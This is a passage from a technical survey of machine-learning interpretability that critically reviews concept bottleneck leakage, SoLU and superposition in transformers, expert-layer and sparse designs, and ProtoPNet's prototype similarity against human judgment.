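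Large weights do not show what decides a prediction, because a linear predictor multiplies each weight by its input and adds up the products. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, while the unnamed activations have no such limit, so a small weight on a large activation can contribute more than a large weight on a concept. Five hundred small contributions can also add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid scores almost 26 points higher than the independent model, which suggests that information from outside the concept list decides many of the hybrid's answers.

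Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, offer a more direct measure. They run the model a second time in "bottleneck mode", with the side channel's output replaced by something that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training set. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that get the same label both times. If the bird hybrid did no better in bottleneck mode than the independent model, at least 25.7% of its labels would have to change, so its score could not exceed about 74%. (On 1,000 test images, the inequality that Debot and Marra use puts the true score within 4.3 points of the measured one with 95% confidence. The paper's own example gives 2 points.)

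This weakens two of Espinosa Zarlenga's arguments. The first is that claims about lost interpretability cannot be tested because nobody has defined interpretability. But the claim "the concepts alone would have produced this label" can be tested, and the score measures how often it holds. The second is that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. An incomplete list cannot fully account for the true label, but the model's own prediction still follows entirely from the concept values it displays. For example, the independent bird model is wrong more than half the time, but a user can trace each mistake to 22 concept values.

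Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that ROC-AUC, intervention curves and weights are the field's usual proxies, and uses them to show that a well-trained leaky model does no worse on them. The results support that limited claim, but they also suggest that these proxies don't measure what critics of leakage care about.

### What a response to corrections proves

The position paper also reports an experiment on an ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned one neuron near the output to each of the 22 bird concepts and trained the network with the full-intervention loss, but without rewarding it for predicting the concepts. The network still became more accurate as true concept values replaced the neurons' values. The neurons also learned to predict their assigned concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.79%.

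This supports the simplicity hypothesis, since the encoder learned to put information about each concept in the neurons where training had inserted that concept's true values, although nothing rewarded it for this. The concept labels did affect training, because computing the loss involves inserting them into the neurons.

The experiment counts against the defence if passing the intervention test is meant to show that a model's reasoning is readable. A network that was not a concept model passed the test, even though its neurons tracked the concepts much less well than the hybrid's scores did. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already introduced a way to intervene on ordinary networks, with a fine-tuning procedure that makes the interventions more effective. Designers can therefore train a model to respond to corrections without making the rest of it any easier to read.

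An intervention tests what the label predictor does with concept values supplied by a person, not with the model's own values. The energy-based model is an extreme case because it uses its concepts only once someone intervenes.

Even when a model improves with every correction, leakage may be the reason. This can happen in CEMs, which represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the vector that matches the truth. If training includes interventions, the encoder can learn to put more information about the label into the matching vector than into the other one. A correction then gives the label predictor more information about the label as well as the right concept value. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset.

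They conclude that a model leaks if its accuracy falls when an intervention replaces predicted concept values with true ones, but that it may still leak if accuracy rises. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a steady rise in accuracy as a sign of minimal leakage, but a rise isn't enough to show that. A lack of response to corrections is also ambiguous. One probabilistic design tested by Skirzyński and colleagues hardly reacted because its vectors for "present" and "absent" had become nearly identical.

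A stricter version of the test also enters wrong values on purpose. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reasons that a model which bypasses its concepts should gain little from correct values and lose little from incorrect ones. This version detects a model that ignores its concepts, but not one that uses them together with a side channel. Debot and Marra likewise argue that using the concepts is a weaker requirement than not relying on the side channel. Bottleneck mode tests the stronger requirement, so the two tests should be used together.

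### Corrections one at a time

The full-intervention loss trains the model for a user who corrects every concept, but real users correct only a few. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 people, some of whom could change any of six displayed concepts. In a task with two sparrow species, these participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. About a third of these participants never changed anything.

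Participants who could change concepts classified 83% of the birds correctly, against 79% for those who saw only the model's label, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding participants who never changed a concept raised the figure to 86% and made the difference statistically significant. People who choose to change concepts may also be more careful in general, although the same exclusion made no difference in the other study, on fraudulent emails. Changing concepts did not improve accuracy there, perhaps because concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to judge than the colour of a bird's chest. Bogani and colleagues trained their models independently, so their results do not show how well people would do with a leaky model.

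*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that sufficiency and localization do not guarantee that a partial correction to a leaky model helps. The proof uses the table's mixed side channel, which stores 1 when the predicted concept and the missing concept differ.

Suppose again that the encoder wrongly marks the listed concept as present in an image of class A. The missing concept is absent, so the side channel stores 1. The label predictor receives 1 from both and predicts C. When a person corrects the concept to 0, the side channel stays at 1 and the prediction changes to B, which is also wrong. If the classes stand for the quantities A = 0, B = 10, C = 1 and D = 11, the correction increases the error from 1 to 10. With an encoder that is wrong 1% of the time, localization holds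 exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. Moving B and D further from A and C increases the harm without limit.

The position paper already acknowledged that the two conditions are not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the label predictor, and the proof shows how much. But the label predictor in the proof was not trained with the full-intervention loss, which would penalise the answer B, so the proof does not show that the loss fails.

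Verghese and colleagues drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained hybrids on each. They then replaced predicted concepts with true ones in 512 random orders and recorded the average label loss along the way. When the hybrids were trained without the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by 0.0198 on average. With it, correcting all 50 lowered the label loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than before any correction.

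That percentage sounds worse than it is, because it counts any rise above 0.00000001. The largest rise in each model's sampled orders averaged 0.0054, or a drop of about half a percent in the probability typically given to the right species. But these figures are averages over 2,374 test images, so the many corrections that help can hide those that badly mislead the model about a few birds. A clinician correcting a single case needs to know about these exceptions.

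Harm was more common when the concept list was less complete. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and side-channel values, including the encoder's mistakes. They suggest that a correction then produces a combination the predictor has not seen. Partial corrections can also produce unfamiliar combinations when the list is complete, if a person changes one concept but not a closely related one. A drop in accuracy partway through a series of corrections is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than a drop after the last one.

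They add a loss that penalises any rise in the label loss when one more concept is corrected after a random set has already been corrected. Together with the full-intervention loss, it cut the average worst rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004 and the share of correction orders that did any harm to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) present a model that learns how the side channel's values vary with the concept scores. When a person corrects a concept, the model adjusts the related side-channel values to match. They report that it is more accurate than competing models when the concept list is incomplete, and that interventions still work. But the side channel's values still have no names, so a reader of the concept scores learns no more than before.

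Users make few corrections and get some of them wrong, so a fair comparison should give each model the same small number of imperfect corrections. The expert in the robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues is also imperfect. The table shows accuracy with the benchmark's "oracle" concept list.

| Design | No corrections | One perfect correction at most | One expert correction at most |
|---|---|---|---|
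| Standard CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 89.0% |
| Energy-based CBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 82.8% |

The energy-based model was the most accurate before any corrections. After one correction, its accuracy fell and the ranking of the models reversed.

### Where a leaky model is enough

A leaky model is good enough when users want the right label and can judge the model by its results. Someone identifying birds is better served by a leaky model that is right 73% of the time than by a fully explained one that is right 48% of the time. Users can also give a leaky model hints. For example, a radiologist can tell it that bone spurs are present before it processes the x-ray. Before relying on such a model, a designer should measure its accuracy after one, three and all corrections, include some wrong corrections, and check whether any individual cases got worse. The test images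 should come from the setting where people will use the model, because leakage may severely weaken interventions when the data change, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts.

A leaky model is unsuitable when the concept scores have to serve as the reasons for a decision. An auditor checking that a lending model ignores applicants' ethnicity learns little from a concept list that omits ethnicity if the model also has a side channel. A scientist who wants to know how much bone spurs determine an arthritis grade cannot rely on the concept weights if they were fitted alongside 500 unnamed activations. In these cases a leak-free model is better, even if it is less accurate. If its accuracy is too low to be useful, the concept list needs more work.

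Some users need both accuracy and reasons, and for them the side channel should at least be separate and removable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design that drops the whole side channel at random during training, so that users can later switch it off and get a prediction from the concepts alone. Running the model both ways on each case shows where the side channel changes the answer. In the cancer example, if the biopsy concepts pointed to one treatment and the full model to another, a clinician would know to look for something the biopsy does not show. The comparison is reliable only if the concept scores themselves don't leak, so a designer should pass them on as hard concepts or check them for leakage first.

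## How to tell whether superposition was removed or moved

In a leaky concept model, information about the label bypasses the named concepts. A language model has no list of named concepts, but a design that makes some of its neurons interpretable can leave a similar route for information those neurons don't represent. SoLU is the best-documented case, partly because Elhage and colleagues found this route in their own design and reported it along with the gain in interpretability.

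### How SoLU favours single neurons

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Its neurons are the numbers between the two multiplications. Many transformers use the activation function GeLU, which is applied to each neuron separately and is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). Sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, so GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0.

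SoLU replaces sigmoid with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, so a large activation in one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. In a layer of four neurons, activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 2, 0, 2 and 0.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a feature has strength 4 on one of them, with the other neurons at zero. The active neuron's softmax share is exp(4)/(exp(4) + 7), or 0.89, so SoLU reduces the feature to 3.55, a loss of 11%. If a feature instead has strength 1 on each of four neurons, each neuron's share is exp(1)/(4 · exp(1) + 4), or about 0.18, so the feature falls from 1 to 0.18 on each, a loss of 82%. A single-neuron feature of strength 2, whose vector is as long as the spread feature's, would still keep about half its strength. Training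 should therefore move the features that matter most onto neurons of their own.

Used alone, SoLU made a model perform only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The superposition hypothesis predicts a loss like this, because SoLU shrinks features that are spread across many neurons until later layers can barely use them, which leaves the model with fewer usable features.

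### What the layer norm let back in

Elhage and colleagues then added a layer norm directly after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This restored the lost performance. At every size tested, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

After SoLU, the spread feature is 0.18 on four neurons and 0 on the other four. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.09, so layer norm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, gives +1 on the feature's neurons and −1 on the rest. Layer norm would give the same output for the original vector of ones and zeros, whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the drop from 1 to 0.18 makes no difference to the next layer.

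The same cancellation happens for any input. Call the softmax denominator S. SoLU divides every entry by S, which also divides the mean and the standard deviation by S, and so S drops out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / S) = LN(x · exp(x))

The neurons competed only through the division by S, and the layer norm cancels that division, so the competition never reaches the later layers. Elhage and colleagues judged whether neurons were interpretable from the activations before the layer norm, where the competition is still present. Part of the gain they measured could therefore come from a division that doesn't affect the model's output.

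The effect of x · exp(x) does reach the later layers. This function turns 4 into 218 and 1 into 2.7, so strong features can become so large that weak ones hardly register. The table shows what both steps do to the two features from the example.

| Active features | After SoLU | After layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| Spread feature only | 0.18 on its four neurons | +1 on its four neurons, −1 on the others |
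| Single-neuron feature only | 3.55 on its neuron | 2.65 on its neuron, −0.38 on the others |
| Both | 3.19 on the single neuron, 0.04 on the four | 2.65 on the single neuron, −0.36 on the four, −0.40 on the other three |

When the spread feature is active alone, its neurons end up 2 units above the others. When the strong single-neuron feature is active too, the difference shrinks to 0.04. Elhage and colleagues suggest that in SoLU models, features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and spread features have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is active. If so, superposition has moved to the inputs on which the readable neurons are inactive.

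The return of the lost performance fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the layer norm may also have helped training in the way Elhage and colleagues intended. They call it circumstantial evidence for superposition. A more direct test would set every SoLU activation below some threshold to zero before the layer norm and measure the loss, the model's prediction error. The loss should hardly change if the model relies on the large, readable activations, and should rise if it relies on spread features. In the first row of the table, a threshold of 0.2 would erase the spread feature completely.

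Equal performance doesn't show whether superposition was removed or moved, because models that perform alike can work differently inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes joining layers of a GeLU model to layers of a SoLU model through a small trained connection. This exposed differences between the two designs that ordinary language tasks did not easily reveal.

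### Sixty neurons from each model

To measure the gain, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models of five sizes. Three of the authors judged 60 neurons from each model, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, a judge spent 1 to 2 minutes on about 20 passages of text in which the neuron fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. The judge counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

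In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share was 33% in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model.

Sixty neurons is a small sample. The standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60 )

The standard error is about 8.8 percentage points for both comparisons. The 25-point gap is nearly three standard errors and appeared at four model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 9-point gap at 64 layers is about one standard error, or 5 neurons out of 60, so the true gap could easily be zero.

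Elhage and colleagues conclude from the 64-layer result that SoLU still helps at this size, but that its benefit drops sharply. The sample is too small to establish either conclusion. The gain at 64 layers is only about 1.6 standard errors below the pooled gain of the smaller models. They suggest that neurons in large models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or that something about deep models weakens SoLU's effect. A researcher would want a larger sample of neurons before choosing between these explanations. A 9-point gap would reach two standard errors with about 230 neurons per model.

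The standard error also leaves out disagreement between the judges. One judge found about 20% of ordinary neurons readable and the other two found about 40%, while all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons readable. The gain was therefore about 40 percentage points for the first judge and about 20 for the others. The first judge seemed less willing to ignore weak firings.

The SoLU models also have an extra layer norm that the ordinary model lacks, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of SoLU. Elhage and colleagues tested a 16-layer model with the layer norm but not SoLU. Its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so up to half the gain at that size may come from the layer norm. With 60 neurons per model, each half of the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the split is a rough guess.

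### What the strongest activations leave out

A neuron that fires strongly only on music can still fire weakly on many unrelated things. The judges had little chance to notice this because they saw passages chosen for strong firings. They also saw few cases where the pattern was present but the neuron did not fire.

Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. In a caveat added after publication, they wrote that further experiments had made them doubt this, at least once researchers optimise for readable large activations. They concluded that the strongest activations are probably a poor guide for architecture experiments.

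This weakness is especially likely to affect results for SoLU, which preserves large activations and shrinks small ones. A neuron can be easy to interpret at its peak activations but hard to interpret overall. The measure is also taken before the layer norm, so it misses complexity that has moved past that point.

The original paper already included an informal check of the weaker activations. One author chose a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the layer norm by whether they fitted that pattern. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the layer norm than before it. This is expected if features spread across neurons pass through as small activations and the layer norm enlarges them again.

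The check covered one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew the source of each one. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but believe the effect is real because it was so striking. A stronger check would use randomly chosen neurons and hide the source of each example from the sorter. It would also include the model with the layer norm but not SoLU, to find out whether layer norm alone brings in unrelated activations.

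Despite these problems, Elhage and colleagues saw SoLU as a net improvement. They had made almost no progress on neurons in early MLP layers of ordinary models, but easily understood many in SoLU models. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron that fires on a number only when it is a count of people.

Some of this evidence does not depend on strong activations. In a one-layer model, a researcher can read a neuron's effect on the next token directly from the weights. One such neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Its weights raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words, as expected if the neuron represents base64.

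Whether these discoveries outweigh the hidden features depends on the purpose. Every extra interpretable neuron helps in exploring what language models learn. The extra neurons help little in showing that a model does not represent a certain concept, because that concept could be among the features spread across neurons. Elhage and colleagues themselves warn that looking only at SoLU activations could give a false sense of understanding everything.

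### Why the group turned to sparse autoencoders

SoLU left room for superposition, so a natural next step was to build models that couldn't have any. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to do this by largely the same group that developed SoLU, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition cannot occur in such a model, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

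They explain why with a small example. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the other three quarters of the time. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two.

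| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The neuron with two unrelated meanings gives the lower cross-entropy loss, so training favours it. Removing superposition is therefore not enough to make neurons readable. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot produce language models in which each neuron has only one meaning, though their argument does not rule out partial improvement.

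The last column scores the same predictions by squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Both neurons score 0.5, so the neuron with two meanings no longer scores better. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues give this as a reason to expect cleaner features from them.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. It examined features over their whole range of activation, because the SoLU study had judged neurons only by their strongest activations. An autoencoder is trained after the model, so it can't make the model's features harder to find, as a change of architecture can.

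But readable features from an autoencoder do not show that the model had superposition, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition. Later comparisons with simpler methods raised further doubts about how much these autoencoders add.

### SoLU on the chessboard

Other researchers kept working on architectures. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) extends SoLU to small image networks to reduce interference between features. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues tested SoLU on chess, where a program can check what a neuron has detected.

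They trained eight-layer language models on written records of chess games. Each board position has known properties, such as a knight on a particular square. For each property, their coverage score takes the F1 score of the neuron that best detects it, then averages these across properties. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, so a neuron can't score well on a few convincing examples alone. The reconstruction score measures how well the activations together recover the board.

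| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

By these measures, SoLU makes models less interpretable. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support, and they call for a re-evaluation of the field.

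The result does not refute the 2022 count, because a neuron can have a clear meaning that is not on the list of board properties, and a model of chess notation is very different from a general language model. A SoLU model's score may also depend on whether researchers read its activations before or after the layer norm, so a complete retest would report both scores.

### Expert layers and the size of the search

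The two best designs in the table use a mixture of experts, which replaces an MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The Switch Transformer is a standard example. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to be more interpretable. It makes the activations within each expert sparser and routes tokens to the experts with the fewest active neurons.

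Part of their advantage may come from having more neurons. The score uses the best neuron for each property, so it favours designs with more neurons to choose from. Yang and colleagues gave all models the same number of active parameters, but the ordinary MLP layers had 4,096 neurons, while the Switch and MoE-X layers had eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 in total. Widening an ordinary layer also raised coverage in their preliminary tests. A second baseline with the same total number of neurons would help separate the effect of experts from the effect of width.

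Dividing a model into experts should reduce superposition, because when the router sends each input to one expert, features in different experts can't interfere with each other. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy models that compress and reconstruct made-up features. With the same total number of parameters, models with more experts had less superposition.

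In the toy experiments, the ordinary model still reconstructed the features better at every level of sparsity, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "having less superposition", and they note that neurons can stay polysemantic even when features do not interfere. Their result therefore does not show that the neurons became easier to interpret.

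In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 existing language models, six with experts and six without. For each of 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "denominator in a formula", they trained classifiers on only a few neurons. In the expert models, classifiers using a single neuron often scored close to the best result reached with more neurons, while single-neuron classifiers did much worse in ordinary models. One expert model that uses about 1 billion parameters per token beat a 7-billion-parameter ordinary model from the same family.

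This is stronger evidence than the toy models provide, but two choices in the method favour experts. One is again the size of the search. Herbst and colleagues took the best result for each concept from any layer and any expert, so within one model family they compared the best of 1,024 experts with the best of 32 ordinary layers.

They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron perfectly identifies verbs among the tokens its expert receives, but the router sends half of all verbs elsewhere. The neuron would get a perfect score while missing half the verbs. Some of the complexity has moved to the router and the other experts, which the score doesn't measure, so a researcher would have to understand them too to find out how the model handles verbs.

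Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe each expert as a whole in one sentence, and most descriptions passed a test on new examples. The positive examples came from the 40 passages, out of 2 million tokens, in which each expert had the strongest effect. The descriptions may therefore not fit what an expert does the rest of the time, which is the same weakness as in the SoLU study. They acknowledge that some superposition probably remains, possibly including superposition between experts.

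Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that individual experts remain polysemantic and that the interpretable unit is a token's path through the experts in successive layers. For example, a colon in a clock time takes a different path from a colon in Python code. In one model, tokens that took the same path through nine layers often had the same meaning across English, Chinese and Spanish.

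With 32 experts per layer, though, there are about 35 trillion possible nine-layer paths, and the sample had only about 10 million tokens. Any division that fine is likely to produce narrow groups. For comparison, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the part of the activations that the router does not use, and at least 95% of these groups also passed an automated check for readability. They mostly contained the same token repeated, whereas groups based on the part the router uses contained about four different tokens in every ten. The comparison shows that routing follows a token's function more than its spelling, but not that paths are easier to interpret than other fine groupings.

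### Designs that set small activations to zero

SoLU makes small activations smaller, but the layer norm can enlarge them again. Setting them to exactly zero prevents this, because rescaling can't recover them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. The model keeps the 8 largest activations in each MLP layer and sets the other 8,184 to zero.

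To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the passages that activated it most, then use that description to distinguish 10 new passages that activated the neuron from 10 that did not. They sampled the activating passages with weights based on activation strength, so weaker activations also had some effect on the score. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |
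| Ordinary model with the same loss | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same number of neurons | 0.667 |

The baseline with the same loss shows that the Sparse Transformer's gain does not come from worse predictions, and the equally wide baseline shows that width alone does not explain it. Each score is an average over 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the Sparse Transformer's 95% interval does not overlap with either baseline's.

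The model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. These results support the idea that a design without superposition needs more neurons.

Even in the Sparse Transformer, features are still crowded in the vector that carries information between layers. This vector has only 256 entries, which all 8,192 neurons in a layer have to share when they pass on their results. The score covers only the neurons, so it does not measure crowding in this vector.

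*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap. Before each MLP layer, the model rewrites the incoming vector as a few active features from a large fixed dictionary and discards the rest. The MLP layer can use only the features that are kept, so a feature cannot reach it spread across many small leftovers. The bottleneck rescales its output to the length of its input, as a layer norm might, but this cannot restore a dropped feature.

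Positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so Mack and colleagues split each feature in two before interpreting it. The resulting features matched or beat those of a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model, both in tests of concept detection and in experiments that used the features to change the model's behaviour.

Loss was within about 1% of the ordinary models', but training took much more compute. The larger version, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that the ordinary model reached after 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as it does for an ordinary model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a different method, setting most of the connections between neurons to zero, which takes even more compute.

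## How to check prototype similarity against human judgment

Like a concept bottleneck model, ProtoPNet passes every prediction through a set of readable scores that a user can add up by hand. It has no hidden route like the one that the layer norm opened in SoLU models. Readers take a high score to mean that the image visibly resembles the prototype, but that may be wrong, and only people can judge the resemblance.

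### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network that Chen and colleagues took from existing image classifiers and trained further. This backbone produces the 7 by 7 grid of vectors mentioned earlier. Each of the 49 vectors, called a latent patch, corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph.

The network also stores 10 prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The network measures how far each prototype is from all 49 latent patches and turns every distance into a similarity score:

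score = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance between the two vectors, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table uses ε = 0.0001.

| Distance | Squared distance d | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a match anywhere in the photograph counts. For each species, it then multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts the species with the largest total. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against a prototype of its wing.

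The weight between a prototype and its own species starts at 1, and the weights between it and every other species start at −0.5. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely more on resemblance to the right species and less on a lack of resemblance to the wrong ones.

During most of training, a prototype is only a list of numbers. A step called projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from any training photograph of its species, so the prototype can be shown as a picture. To draw the picture, the software enlarges the grid of scores for that photograph to full size and puts a box around the top 5% of pixels. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below the ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it, depending on the backbone.

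Training rewards correct labels, pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. Neither training nor the similarity formula takes account of what a person sees. If two patches have nearby vectors because they share a background common in photographs of one species, they score as high as if they showed the same wing.

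Chen and colleagues report that the patches nearest to each prototype generally showed the same thing, such as albatross heads or yellow wing stripes, and that most exceptions were background patches, which they could remove. They gave examples but no count.

### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network scores two patches as similar if and only if a person finds them similar. They argue that a resemblance explains a decision only to someone who finds the two things alike for the same reasons. Anyone else would have to interpret the latent vectors, which are not human-readable.

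Each direction of this match matters to users. If high-scoring patches don't look alike, the explanations on the screen are misleading. If patches that look alike get very different scores, users can't anticipate what the network will do with a new photograph. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions on the bird photographs. (They print the score with the plain distance where Chen and colleagues square it, so a score of 4.6 would need a distance of 0.01 under their formula.)

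For the first direction, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place. They searched for small pixel changes that would raise the prototype's score somewhere else and lower it at the original place. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In the example that gave the experiment its name, a head prototype moved from the bird's head to its stomach, where it scored even higher, and the network still classified the species correctly.

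The printed pictures are selected successes, but an appendix gives the success rates. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified photographs at random and tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for one backbone and in 93% for another. This definition of success is lenient, because moving one prototype in five is enough, and its score at the new place only has to beat its score at the old place, which the search was also lowering. The rate also counts any new place, whether or not a person would find the match absurd.

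Ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. When Hoffmann and colleagues used it against the ProtoPNets' predictions, accuracy fell to zero. The experiment therefore shows that ProtoPNet's explanations are about as fragile as its predictions, but not how often the network matches a head to a stomach in unaltered photographs.

The second test uses JPEG compression, which discards detail to save space, and needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all their training photographs to 20% quality, and trained networks on these and the uncompressed photographs of the other 100. They then compared the top prototype's score on test photographs of the first 100 species with and without compression. In the printed examples, which are again selected successes, the score dropped sharply without compression even though the two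 versions look almost the same. The paper doesn't report how often such drops occurred.

Three networks identified the right species in 80 to 82% of test photographs compressed in the same pattern as the training set, but in only 45 to 50% of the original photographs. The networks had learned to use compression as a sign of certain species. A user would have seen only that one bird's head looked like another, with no hint that compression was part of the match. This is the more worrying result in practice because it can happen whenever training images come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues single out medical imaging, where people are worse at spotting a bad match than they are with birds.

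### What 950 participants made of the explanations

Hoffmann and colleagues judged resemblance themselves, while Kim and colleagues recruited 950 people online, in 19 studies of 50 participants each, to test four methods. Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a label. BagNet is a network that produces heatmaps and computes its predictions from them. The other two methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and, at each fork, sends an image left or right depending on whether it contains that fork's prototype.

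In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the label they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

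| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct label picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet, accepting its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 5 points for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. But they still accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

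These figures don't show how much of the trust came from the explanations. Kim and colleagues compared participants' answers with chance and did not run a version without explanations, because participants would have had no information to go on. Some people may tend to say "yes" when a computer gives an answer.

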